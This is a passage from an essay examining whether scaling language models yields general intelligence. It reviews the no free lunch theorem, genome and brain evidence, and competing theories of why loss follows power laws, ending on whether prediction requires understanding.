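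Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these three observations, and each of the 19 possible outputs for 0 belongs to 19¹⁵ of them. If all the functions are equally likely, no method of predicting the output for 0 can do better than one chance in 19, and the answer most people would guess, 0, is no more likely than any other.

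Learning from earlier problems doesn't help, because they have no logical connection to the next one. Evolution doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a random function. Each day, only the creatures that give the right answer survive. After three days, all the survivors have been right three times, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. So a learner has to start with some preference among the possibilities, which researchers call an inductive bias.

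Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* to argue that an intelligence good at everything computable isn't feasible. They think people are specialists too. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because we compare him with other humans, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that with real limits on all three, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but premise 1 doesn't require more than that fraction. A system that could learn most of the cognitive work people do would count as AGI even if it failed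 on nearly all mathematical functions.

The usual answer to the no free lunch theorem is that it averages over all problems, and the vast majority of them have no pattern. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) faults the assumption that all problems are equally likely, under which training data provide no evidence about unseen cases. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for real situations. Short programs are so scarce that at most about one in 500 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string, so data drawn uniformly are almost always noise.

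Real data compress well, and neural networks seem biased towards the kind of structure such data contain. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables with no spatial structure, including data on airline delays and advertising clicks, into images, and networks designed for vision still generalised on them. GPT-3 assigned much higher probabilities to number sequences that short expressions could generate, and untrained language models with random parameters had a similar bias.

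Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Ebtekar and colleagues object that "simple" depends on the language of description, and that citing a bias's past success to justify it assumes what the theorem puts in doubt. They propose measuring simplicity relative to all the information a learner can access. They prove that a predictor can substantially outperform Solomonoff induction that has access to the same information only if the predictor's code contains extra information about the data.

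Sterkenburg is more sceptical. One can describe any computable predictor as an approximation of Solomonoff induction by choosing a suitable universal computer, so the description explains very little. He would prefer researchers to work out which assumptions each method makes and where they fail. A predictor that is close to the ideal on average can also do badly in unusual cases. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that approximation can substantially worsen predictions in environments with a small prior probability.

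A learner needs a bias, but this doesn't require a long recipe, because a preference for short and fast programs can be stated in one line. We don't know from theory whether a bias that short can make learning practical across the range of subjects people master. People do master them, so the next question is how much information it takes to build a human learner.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which gives the genome a capacity of about 6.2 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes. The brain it helps to build has 86 billion neurons, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, and roughly 100 trillion connections between them. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000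 times what the genome can hold.

A central question in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) is how a comparatively simple genome can give rise to trillions of connections. The genome is too small to list them all, so it must contain compressed rules for growing connections and for changing them with experience. Any other information in the adult brain must come from the environment or from chance during development.

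This is good evidence that a recipe can be much smaller than the learner it produces, but weaker evidence that the recipe is short by a programmer's standards. Carmack's estimate of tens of thousands of lines comes to one or two megabytes at 40 characters a line, and the genome could hold several hundred times as much. The brain's recipe probably takes up much less than the whole genome, since the genome also has to build every other organ and much of it has no known function. But nobody yet knows which part of the genome specifies how people learn.

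Some of the inherited information is also knowledge. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. In his view, animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brain connections. Shuvaev and colleagues give the examples of a spider that can build a web soon after birth and a monkey that fears snakes. A human-designed recipe that copied only the brain's learning rules might therefore learn much more slowly than a child.

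Innate wiring makes the recipe longer but doesn't turn it into a list of abilities. Natural selection had no time to prepare people for algebra, programming or chess, or for writing, which is only about five thousand years old. People learn these with innate wiring that evolved for other purposes. Nobody needs a longer genome to study a new subject, which meets the condition that a simple recipe needs no addition for each new ability. Learners do need teachers and books, but those count as data, not as part of the recipe.

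We also can't infer from the size of the genome how hard its contents were to find. Evolution's long search could have produced something compact that still contains thousands of arbitrary-looking settings that work only in combination, and an engineer might not find them in a lifetime.

### One cortex and many regions

The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, contributes to vision, hearing, language and planning, but its areas are similar in structure. Most have six layers, with similar types of cells and connections between the layers. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all areas perform the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of what it connects to.

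Experiments on ferrets supported part of this idea. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT redirected connections from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals responded to lights through the rewired pathway as if they saw them. The new visual map was less orderly than a normal one, so the auditory cortex was not an exact substitute for the visual cortex.

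If the same circuit can learn to see or to hear, the genome doesn't have to describe a separate learning method for each sense. But cortical areas differ in the thickness of their layers, the density of their cells and their connections to the rest of the brain. Regions for particular functions appear in roughly the same places in nearly everyone, which suggests that the genome guides where they form. The neocortex also works with the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, whose circuits look quite different, so the brain may use several learning methods. A recipe with several methods would still be short if the number of methods didn't grow with the number of skills.

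### A primate brain with more neurons

In most of the ways that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have measured, the human brain is typical of primates, which suggests that human intelligence didn't require a complicated new design. They count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the expected volumes of grey and white matter for the number in its cortex. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, but the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is normal for a primate, and isn't the highest among primates.

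*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain, in terms of neuron numbers, as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain" with about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. Primate brains pack more neurons into a given volume than the brains of many other mammals. Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is a debate between an invented believer in scaling and an invented sceptic. The believer compares the primate brain to the transformer, an architecture that makes better use of added size than earlier ones did.

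The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. Counting only cortical neurons explains the difference between humans and elephants, but not the difference between humans and some whales. The long-finned pilot whale has around 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number, but it has not developed technology.

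Some evidence suggests that primate brains also differ in their proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann of the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning. It makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. These figures could reflect a special human adaptation or a regular increase in the area's share with primate brain size. *A Brain for Speech* calls the question contentious and concludes that prefrontal cortex seems to expand together with other high-level areas, while the areas most directly connected to the senses and muscles change less.

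The types of cells in a brain may matter as well as their number. In 2013 Han and colleagues put precursors of human glial cells, which support and regulate neurons, into the brains of young mice. The mice later learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a review of how far results in one species carry over to another, notes that primates have almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice, but that substantial differences between species remain.

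The comparison suggests that the step from other apes to humans was mostly an increase in brain size, perhaps with some changes in proportion. It doesn't show that the primate brain was simple to begin with, because a complicated design can also scale well.

### Four readings of the brain

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, takes these facts as evidence that the brain is a universal learning machine. On this view, the genome specifies a simple architecture and a simple learning algorithm, and the brain learns nearly everything else. Cannell's example of addition shows how one general process can produce many specialised ones. Most people memorise a small table of single-digit sums and a short procedure for applying it to longer numbers, and a few go on to learn faster methods.

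Cannell doesn't think humans have a special brain architecture, because their ancestors had too little time to evolve one. Instead, larger brains and longer childhoods allowed our ancestors to pass on knowledge through language, so each generation could learn from all the previous ones. Pilot whales mature faster than humans, live in a less varied environment and have no hands to make tools.

In 2022 Cannell proposed that the ability of an animal or a model depends roughly on the total compute used in its lifetime or training. Cannell estimated that a honey bee uses about 10¹⁷ operations, a raven 2 × 10²², and a human 10²⁵, while the language model Chinchilla used 6 × 10²³. The broad order is plausible, but Cannell chose the examples, and the estimates for brains could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Ranking species by intelligence is also questionable, since animals are good at different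 things. For comparison, Cannell included the computers that ran the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which had done 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing, so compute produces ability only in a system that can learn. Cannell also accepted that AGI might need some new algorithms.

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make brain-like AGI safe, agreed in 2025 that the brain contains a fairly simple core of intelligence but thought that language models don't use it. He expects researchers to find it by running small experiments and puzzling over the results. Every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer, came from this kind of research and not from blind search. One reply is that evolution found the core by blind search, so reinforcement learning on a language model's written reasoning might find it too. That is possible, but nobody can confirm it without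 knowing what the core is.

Cannell and Byrnes draw opposite conclusions about current AI from much the same biology. Evidence from the genome and the cortex supports the view that a compact learner exists, but it doesn't show whether a transformer that predicts text is one too. People can learn from relatively few examples, which is one reason to suspect that transformers and brains differ here.

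Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that a single principle underlies intelligence. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone, and attributed its power to their diversity. He thought that people have many ways of representing a problem and can switch when one fails. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view from the history of innovation. In his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress, he argued that minds become capable mainly by accumulating a great deal of content and many modest improvements, and that insights into general architecture contribute less.

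Minsky could easily be right that a capable mind contains many parts. But people can acquire parts by learning, and the genome is far too small to describe each one separately. His account is a problem for premise 1 only if someone has to design the parts, and Sutton's examples from the history of AI give some reason to think that nobody has to.

Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns how people make progress. A short recipe can still be enough to learn a large body of content if the learner can pick it up from ordinary data, as a student does from books, but not if developers have to build a training task for each skill. The brain shows that learning from ordinary data is possible, but developers may still be relying on separate tasks.

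The strongest version of premise 1, that a short program can learn everything computable, is false for any program that can run. A more limited version is true, because the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, can produce a learner that masters most human subjects, given a human upbringing and a culture to learn from. The human brain does this on about 20 watts. The claim that such a recipe would fit in tens of thousands of lines of code is plausible but unproven. Whether the recipe behind today's scaling curves can also produce a general learner is a separate question.

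## Why loss follows a power law

According to premise 2, loss falls predictably with scale because the current recipe is a general learner. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, which trace the power law to patterns in the data, the arithmetic of the network, or the way training proceeds. Most of these would apply equally to a system with no general ability.

### Curve fitting in many dimensions

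Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treated learning as curve fitting. Suppose the right answer varies smoothly with d variables. A network divides the space of inputs into small cubes and fits a straight-line approximation inside each one. The exponent follows in four steps:

1. It takes s^(−d) cubes with sides of length s to fill the space. With N parameters to spend, s is therefore proportional to N^(−1/d).
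2. A smooth curve bends away from a straight line by an amount proportional to the square of the distance, so the error inside a cube is proportional to s².
3. The reducible loss is proportional to the square of the error, which is s⁴.
4. Substituting for s makes the reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

With four dimensions, doubling the parameters halves the reducible loss. With 40 dimensions, it removes only 7%.

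The relevant d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which can be far smaller than the number of input variables. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers can locate any point on it. Since d depends mostly on the data and the task, the theory explains why different architectures can have similar exponents on the same data.

The theory did well where Sharma and Kaplan could control the dimension d. They trained networks to imitate other networks with random parameters and 2 to 19 inputs, and the dimension they measured closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. The theory fits language badly. The 2020 scaling law's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in GPT-type models. This isn't a contradiction, because the theory strictly gives only a lower limit on the exponent, but the limit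 for 90 dimensions is 0.044, little more than half the observed value. The mismatch is worse with Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34, which would imply only 12 dimensions.

### Skills in order of frequency

Language seems to consist of many separate things to know, such as the capital of France or the rule for closing a bracket. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns such skills one at a time, the most frequently useful first. They assumed that the skill ranked k is useful on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), and that lacking a skill adds the same amount of loss each time the skill would have helped. After a model has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss is the total frequency of all the others:

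reducible loss ∝ sum of k^−(α+1) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α) / α

If α is 1, for example, this sum is about 1/10 after ten skills and about 1/20 after twenty. So when the frequency with which skills are useful follows a power law, loss does too.

Two more assumptions connect this to scale. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is α. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, it learns only the skills that appear at least that many times in D tokens, so n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

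The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent. Given Chinchilla's published parameter exponent of 0.34, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. But in the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the data exponent (0.366) is slightly larger than the parameter exponent (0.348). According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts parameter exponents accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

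Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. A separate part of the input identified the puzzle. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell as a smooth power law.

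The pattern was less clear in real language models. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting each of these tokens draws on many skills. They measured an exponent of 0.083 for the family, close to the 0.076 from 2020. Barkeshli and colleagues later found that including a floor in the fit nearly doubles that exponent.

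The skill account doesn't require general ability, since in it, knowing the first thousand skills doesn't make the next one easier to learn. If developers added skills by hand, starting with the most common, loss would fall along the same curve. The account therefore fits the coverage explanation at least as well as it fits premise 2.

### From word counts to learning curves

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025), the chain of reasoning starts from word frequencies:

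1. **Zipf's law.** The frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to k^(−a), where a is slightly above 1.
2. **Heaps' law.** A word has probably appeared in a text of t words once t × k^(−a) reaches about 1. The number of different words so far therefore grows as t^g, where g = 1/a. New words keep turning up, but more and more slowly.
3. **Hilberg's hypothesis.** If each new item brings some unpredictable information, the total information in the text includes a part that also grows as t^g.
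4. **Neural scaling.** The reducible loss on the next word is the rate at which this part is still growing. That rate is proportional to t^(g−1), so the exponent for data is 1 − g.

Dębowski illustrates the chain with an artificial text called the Santa Fe process. Someone tosses a coin once for every whole number and writes down the results. Each token of the text contains a number and the result of its toss, and the numbers appear with frequencies given by Zipf's law. A reader can't predict the result the first time a number appears, but can predict it every time after that if they remember it.

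If a reader only keeps a list of the tosses, their reducible loss falls as a power law in the amount of text they read. The tosses are random, so there is nothing to learn beyond the list. Dębowski points out that a text can require a large memory without having a complex structure.

The predicted exponents match those of real models only loosely. A compression algorithm applied to texts in many languages gives g ≈ 0.8, which in the Santa Fe process would mean exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.095 and 0.076, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28 and 0.34. For more general texts, Dębowski proves only upper limits on the exponents, and the limit for data is again 1 − g, or about 0.20. Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.28 is above that limit, so the estimate of g, the fitted floor or one of the theorem's assumptions must be wrong for Chinchilla's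 training text.

### How far back a model can look

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise predictions from data. Its theory uses two measurable properties of a body of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is available.

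1. The correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). A model can detect the real correlation only where n^(−β) is larger than this, which is up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. Given the previous n tokens, the remaining uncertainty about the next one approaches its floor as n^(−γ).
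4. Substituting the largest detectable distance for n makes the reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent is therefore 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or 0.185. Ten times more text should let a model use context from about 3.7 times further back and should cut the reducible loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141.

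They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The learning curves fell at about the predicted rates, although nobody had adjusted the theory to fit them. In a more demanding test, they plotted a separate learning curve for each length of preceding text and rescaled the axes using only γ and β. The rescaled curves almost coincided.

The result is impressive, but the experiments were small. The models could use only the previous few tens of tokens, whereas current systems handle more than 100,000 and train on trillions. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to estimate γ from trained models because nobody can count every possible context, though different architectures gave consistent values.

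In this account, the text may set the exponent, but only for a learner good enough to reach it. The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within the detectable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and tables of word sequences to fail at this, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast. Of the data-based accounts, this one comes closest to supporting premise 2.

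### Softmax, width and depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that all current language models share the same exponents and that the data mainly affect the coefficients. Their equation for the loss is:

L = L₀ + a / τ^(1/3) + b / m + c / ℓ

L₀ is the floor and τ is training time, adjusted for the learning rate. The width m is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and ℓ is the number of layers.

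The exponent of one-third comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. To give one token a probability near 1, the network must score it far above the others, so training has to keep stretching the scores apart. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out how long this takes. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) gives a version of the argument that is easier to follow. We can call the amount of stretching s.

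1. Most of the remaining loss comes from close calls, where the two best options differ by less than about 1/s before stretching. The share of close calls is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.
2. Training changes s in proportion to how steeply the loss falls with s. The slope of 1/s is proportional to 1/s², so progress slows down as s grows.
3. If s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s², then s³ is proportional to τ. So s grows as τ^(1/3), and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

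The argument applies while the scores are large but still well short of their targets. In the first of these two papers, a one-layer network learned to imitate another from random inputs that contained no power law. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the target probabilities were nearly flat, and as a power law with an exponent close to one-third when they were sharply peaked.

The width term has a geometric explanation. A network has to represent far more words and concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in m dimensions its average squared overlap with any given direction is 1/m, and doubling the width halves this interference.

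Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this on a small network that had to compress and recover up to 10,240 features. When they made the network store only the most common features, the loss was the total frequency of the features left out, as in the skill account, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When they encouraged it to store all the features with overlaps (strong superposition), the loss was close to inversely proportional to width for several quite different frequency distributions, but for very steep distributions the exponent again depended on the data. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and an exponent close to 1.

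Liu and Gore argue that loss falls with depth because most layers do similar work and make partly independent errors. When ℓ independent errors are averaged, the squared error shrinks as 1/ℓ, as it does with repeated measurements.

Together these terms produce a law for compute. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12 × m² × ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, each scales as N^(1/3), where N is the number of parameters, so the reducible loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). In a single pass over the data, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is also one-third. For a given amount of compute C, it is then best to grow both parameters and data as C^(1/2), so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

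A hundred times more compute should therefore remove 54% of the reducible loss. The two Chinchilla equations give about 50% and 56%. Liu and Gore also fitted their equation to the Pythia models, the Chinchilla data and the Farseer family of models, and it matched them well. When they let the time exponent vary, the fits to four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37.

The evidence for width and depth is weaker. Pythia covers a limited range of sizes, and in most of the fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and left out models with too little training. They call the shared exponents a hypothesis that needs more verification.

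### Attention as the bottleneck

A transformer uses softmax in its final layer, which chooses the next token, and in every attention head, which decides how much weight to give each earlier token. In the September 2026 attention paper, Liu and colleagues showed in small networks that a softmax anywhere in the model can cause the one-third exponent if it has to produce a sharply peaked distribution. They also proved that the result holds for a wide range of loss functions.

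Their tests on real models suggest that attention is the main cause. In the largest Pythia model, the scores inside some attention heads kept growing as roughly the cube root of training time, but the final layer's scores did not. They then trained a small Pythia model to match another model's raw scores, which bypasses the final softmax. The final layer soon settled, but some attention scores kept growing, and late in training the loss still followed a power law with an exponent of about one-third.

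They are among the few theorists of scaling laws who discuss intelligence. They suggest that intelligence may require picking out a few relevant items from a vast number of possibilities, so slow power-law training might be unavoidable. Alternatively, language may need such selection only in certain places, and building in some structure could speed up training. They leave the question open. Even if the first possibility is right, the exponent would reflect how hard it is for a network to concentrate on a few items, which can be difficult even when the data require no intelligence.

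In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) derive scaling laws from a model of the matrices inside trained networks, whose eigenvalues often follow power laws. In their model, these power laws come from correlations in the data, how far training has proceeded, and the structure of the network. They argue that data can't be the only source, because different architectures trained on the same dataset have different power laws in their weights. This evidence is about weights, though, while Sharma and Kaplan's point about similar exponents is about loss.

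### Random walks on random graphs

The most useful experiment for premise 2 used data that contained neither language nor a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues began with a random graph, a set of points called nodes with links between some pairs of them. Theirs had 8,192 nodes and about 50,000 links. Every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked, so most nodes had close to the average of 13 neighbours.

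A walker starts at a random node of a graph and at each step moves to a neighbouring node, with each neighbour equally likely. Each node is a token, and the list of nodes visited serves as a sentence. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 50-step walks, using the usual next-token prediction and a single pass over the data. They tried 14 learning rates and three random starting points for training, and kept the best result for each set-up.

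In these walks, the next node depends only on the current one, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. There is no grammar, meaning or long-range structure. A model has to learn that only the current node matters, and then learn each node's neighbours. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 2.6 nats, because the next node could be any of roughly 13 neighbours.

The loss followed clean power laws anyway, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve can look much like a power law over a short range, so Barkeshli and colleagues fitted both, each with a floor. The power law's mean squared error was about 7 times smaller than the exponential's for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. Graphs with 1,000 and 50,000 nodes also produced scaling laws. Results were similar on a graph whose links did follow a power law, though the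 fit for parameters was somewhat worse.

If a program just counted how often each node follows each other node, its reducible loss would fall faster with data than the transformers' did in this experiment. The error in a proportion estimated from D observations is about D^(−1/2), and the loss depends on the square of the error, so the program's reducible loss would fall as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers' loss also followed a smooth power law, but with an exponent of 0.75.

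Barkeshli and colleagues then moved from random walks towards real language in steps. They began with a table of which token follows which in educational web text and generated new text from the table alone. For the next steps they trained transformers with one and two layers on the web text and sampled text from those. Finally, they used the web text itself. Two-layer transformers trained on each kind of text, with the same settings, gave these averages:

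| Training text | Estimated loss floor (nats) | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a table of adjacent tokens | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| From a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| From a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

More conventional training settings gave a parameter exponent of 0.35 for natural text. Text generated by a four-layer transformer gave almost the same results as text from a two-layer one, probably because a two-layer learner can't distinguish the two.

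The simplest text, generated from a table of adjacent words, produced the steepest curves and some of the cleanest fits, so a steep, regular power law is not a sign of intelligence.

These experiments used small models. Barkeshli and colleagues note that the results on random graphs depended on a careful search for good training settings, while those on natural language seemed more robust. They also found that the fitted exponents changed with the range of sizes included. These cautions apply more to the exact exponents than to the main result that a power law in loss doesn't require a power law in the data.

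### Does the text set the exponent?

The theories make different predictions about how fast loss falls with more data:

| Theory or measurement | Exponent for data |
|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, using Chinchilla's parameter exponent | 0.25 |
| Dębowski, from word statistics | 0.20 at most |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia articles | 0.14 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.19 |
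| Liu and Gore, any text | 0.33 |
| Measured: Chinchilla, published fit | 0.28 |
| Measured: Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.37 |
| Measured: random walks | 0.75 |

The two Chinchilla values lie on either side of one-third, the exponent Liu and Gore predict, which favours their account. The random-walk experiment supports their claim that power laws can arise without power laws in the data, but its exponent of 0.75 is more than twice their prediction. In the series of simplified texts, the parameter exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.50 as the text changed, even though the architecture stayed the same. Liu and Gore could answer that their equation describes large, well-trained models and that two-layer networks are too small. But when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent also varied, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

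The accounts may describe different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that early on, when a model's predictions are fairly flat, the statistics of the text determine the exponent. Later, as predictions become sharply peaked, softmax determines the exponent instead, and it approaches one-third. Cagnetta and colleagues trained on modest amounts of text, so they may have seen only the early stage.

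The irreducible loss could also explain much of the gap. The attention paper criticises Cagnetta and colleagues for ignoring it in their data analysis. If that halved the exponents, the true values would be about 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of one-third. But Cagnetta and colleagues calculated their exponents from the text before comparing them with any learning curve, so an error from ignoring the irreducible loss would have to produce the match by accident.

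A decisive experiment would be to train one architecture on several artificial languages with very different values of γ and β. The designers would know the floor of each language, as they do for random walks, and wouldn't have to estimate it from the same curve as the exponent. Training would continue until the predictions were sharply peaked. If the late exponents still followed γ/(2β), the data would be setting them. If they all approached one-third and only the coefficients differed, Liu and Gore would be right. A hundredfold increase in data cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 2.3 if the exponent is 0.185 and by a factor of 4.6 if it is one-third, so the difference would be easy to see with a known floor.

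If the exponent for compute is fixed at one-sixth, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times more compute whatever text a developer collects, and better data lowers the curve without making it steeper. If the exponent depends on the data, a developer might be able to make the curve steeper by choosing different text. Changing the network could also help under either theory.

### One recipe for many kinds of data

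Loss also follows a power law on random walks, where there is nothing intelligent to learn, so a power law in language models isn't good evidence that they learn in a general way. Premise 2 could still be true, since loss on language might fall because the recipe is a general learner, while loss on random walks falls for a more trivial reason. But that claim needs evidence other than the shape of the curve.

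The best reply is that the real evidence is the range of data the recipe works on. Power laws hold for images as well as text, and the same kind of transformer learned both random walks and web pages without anyone writing a special part for either. On this view, the random-graph experiment even helps premise 2, because a recipe tailored to language shouldn't have worked on walks around a random graph.

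This reply is partly convincing, because a recipe that lets a transformer learn from almost any sequence of tokens is close to simple in the sense that matters here. Goldblum and colleagues' results with vision networks on tabular data also support it.

But a tally, a program that counts which symbol follows which, is broad too. It can process text, music, DNA or random walks, and as it sees more data, its loss falls along a power law toward the best that any such table can achieve. Nobody would call it a general intelligence. Its weakness is how low its loss can go. In the experiments with simplified text, the estimated floor was 5.40 nats per token for a table of adjacent tokens and 3.18 for natural language, so even a perfect table would miss roughly two nats per token of structure that a better learner could use.

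Comparing a model's loss with that of simpler methods trained on the same data, across many kinds of data, is therefore a better test of general learning than checking whether the loss follows a power law on each. Transformers do very well on this test for language. On random walks, where simple counting captures everything there is to learn, they have no such advantage and seem to learn less efficiently than counting does.

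This breadth also belongs to the recipe, not to any one trained model. The recipe learned both the random graph and web text, but it took two networks, each trained on its own data, and neither learned what the other did. Someone who accepts the coverage explanation can agree that one recipe learns whatever its training data contain, and still expect each trained model to be good only at what its data covered. The recipe's breadth supports the claim that it is general-purpose, but doesn't show whether learning one subject makes a model better at another.

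## Whether lower loss brings intelligence, and at what cost

We can't use the shape of a loss curve to tell what a model has learned, but how low the curve goes may matter. Premise 3 is that lower loss brings greater ability at a cost people can pay. The best-known argument for this starts from how people produce text.

### Why prediction might require understanding

People write by thinking, so a good enough predictor of their writing may have to reproduce some of the thinking:

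1. Text depends on the facts, causes, motives and logic its writers had in mind.
2. A model first learns common, simple regularities such as spelling, because each one removes a lot of error.
3. Much of the avoidable error that remains is in words that depend on something harder, such as what a character in a story knows or whether a step in a proof follows.
4. A model whose loss keeps falling must therefore begin to model those harder things.

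In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern illustrates this order with rough figures in bits per character (one bit is 0.69 nats):

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Words, punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
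| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person doing the same task |

Most of the improvement in loss comes before the model writes anything sensible. Gwern's example of an error that remains after that is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, but a model that guesses between "he" and "she" because it knows nothing about names and gender loses only one bit on that word. This adds about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. Longer-range mistakes, such as calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern concludes that the last bits are the most valuable, because removing them takes the most intelligence.

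Some experiments support the idea that prediction can force a model to represent things its training data doesn't show directly. Patel's *Will scaling work?* describes one in which researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board, and could then work out the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activations. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the legal moves always depend on the board, while many words in ordinary text can be predicted from simpler patterns.

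### Perfect prediction and reachable prediction

Perfect prediction would almost certainly require understanding. If a model could predict the next character of every possible text as well as a person can, it could do any job that consists of writing. Some text is harder to predict than to write. A scientist recording a measurement only has to read the instrument, but a model predicting the measurement has to infer what it can from the preceding text.

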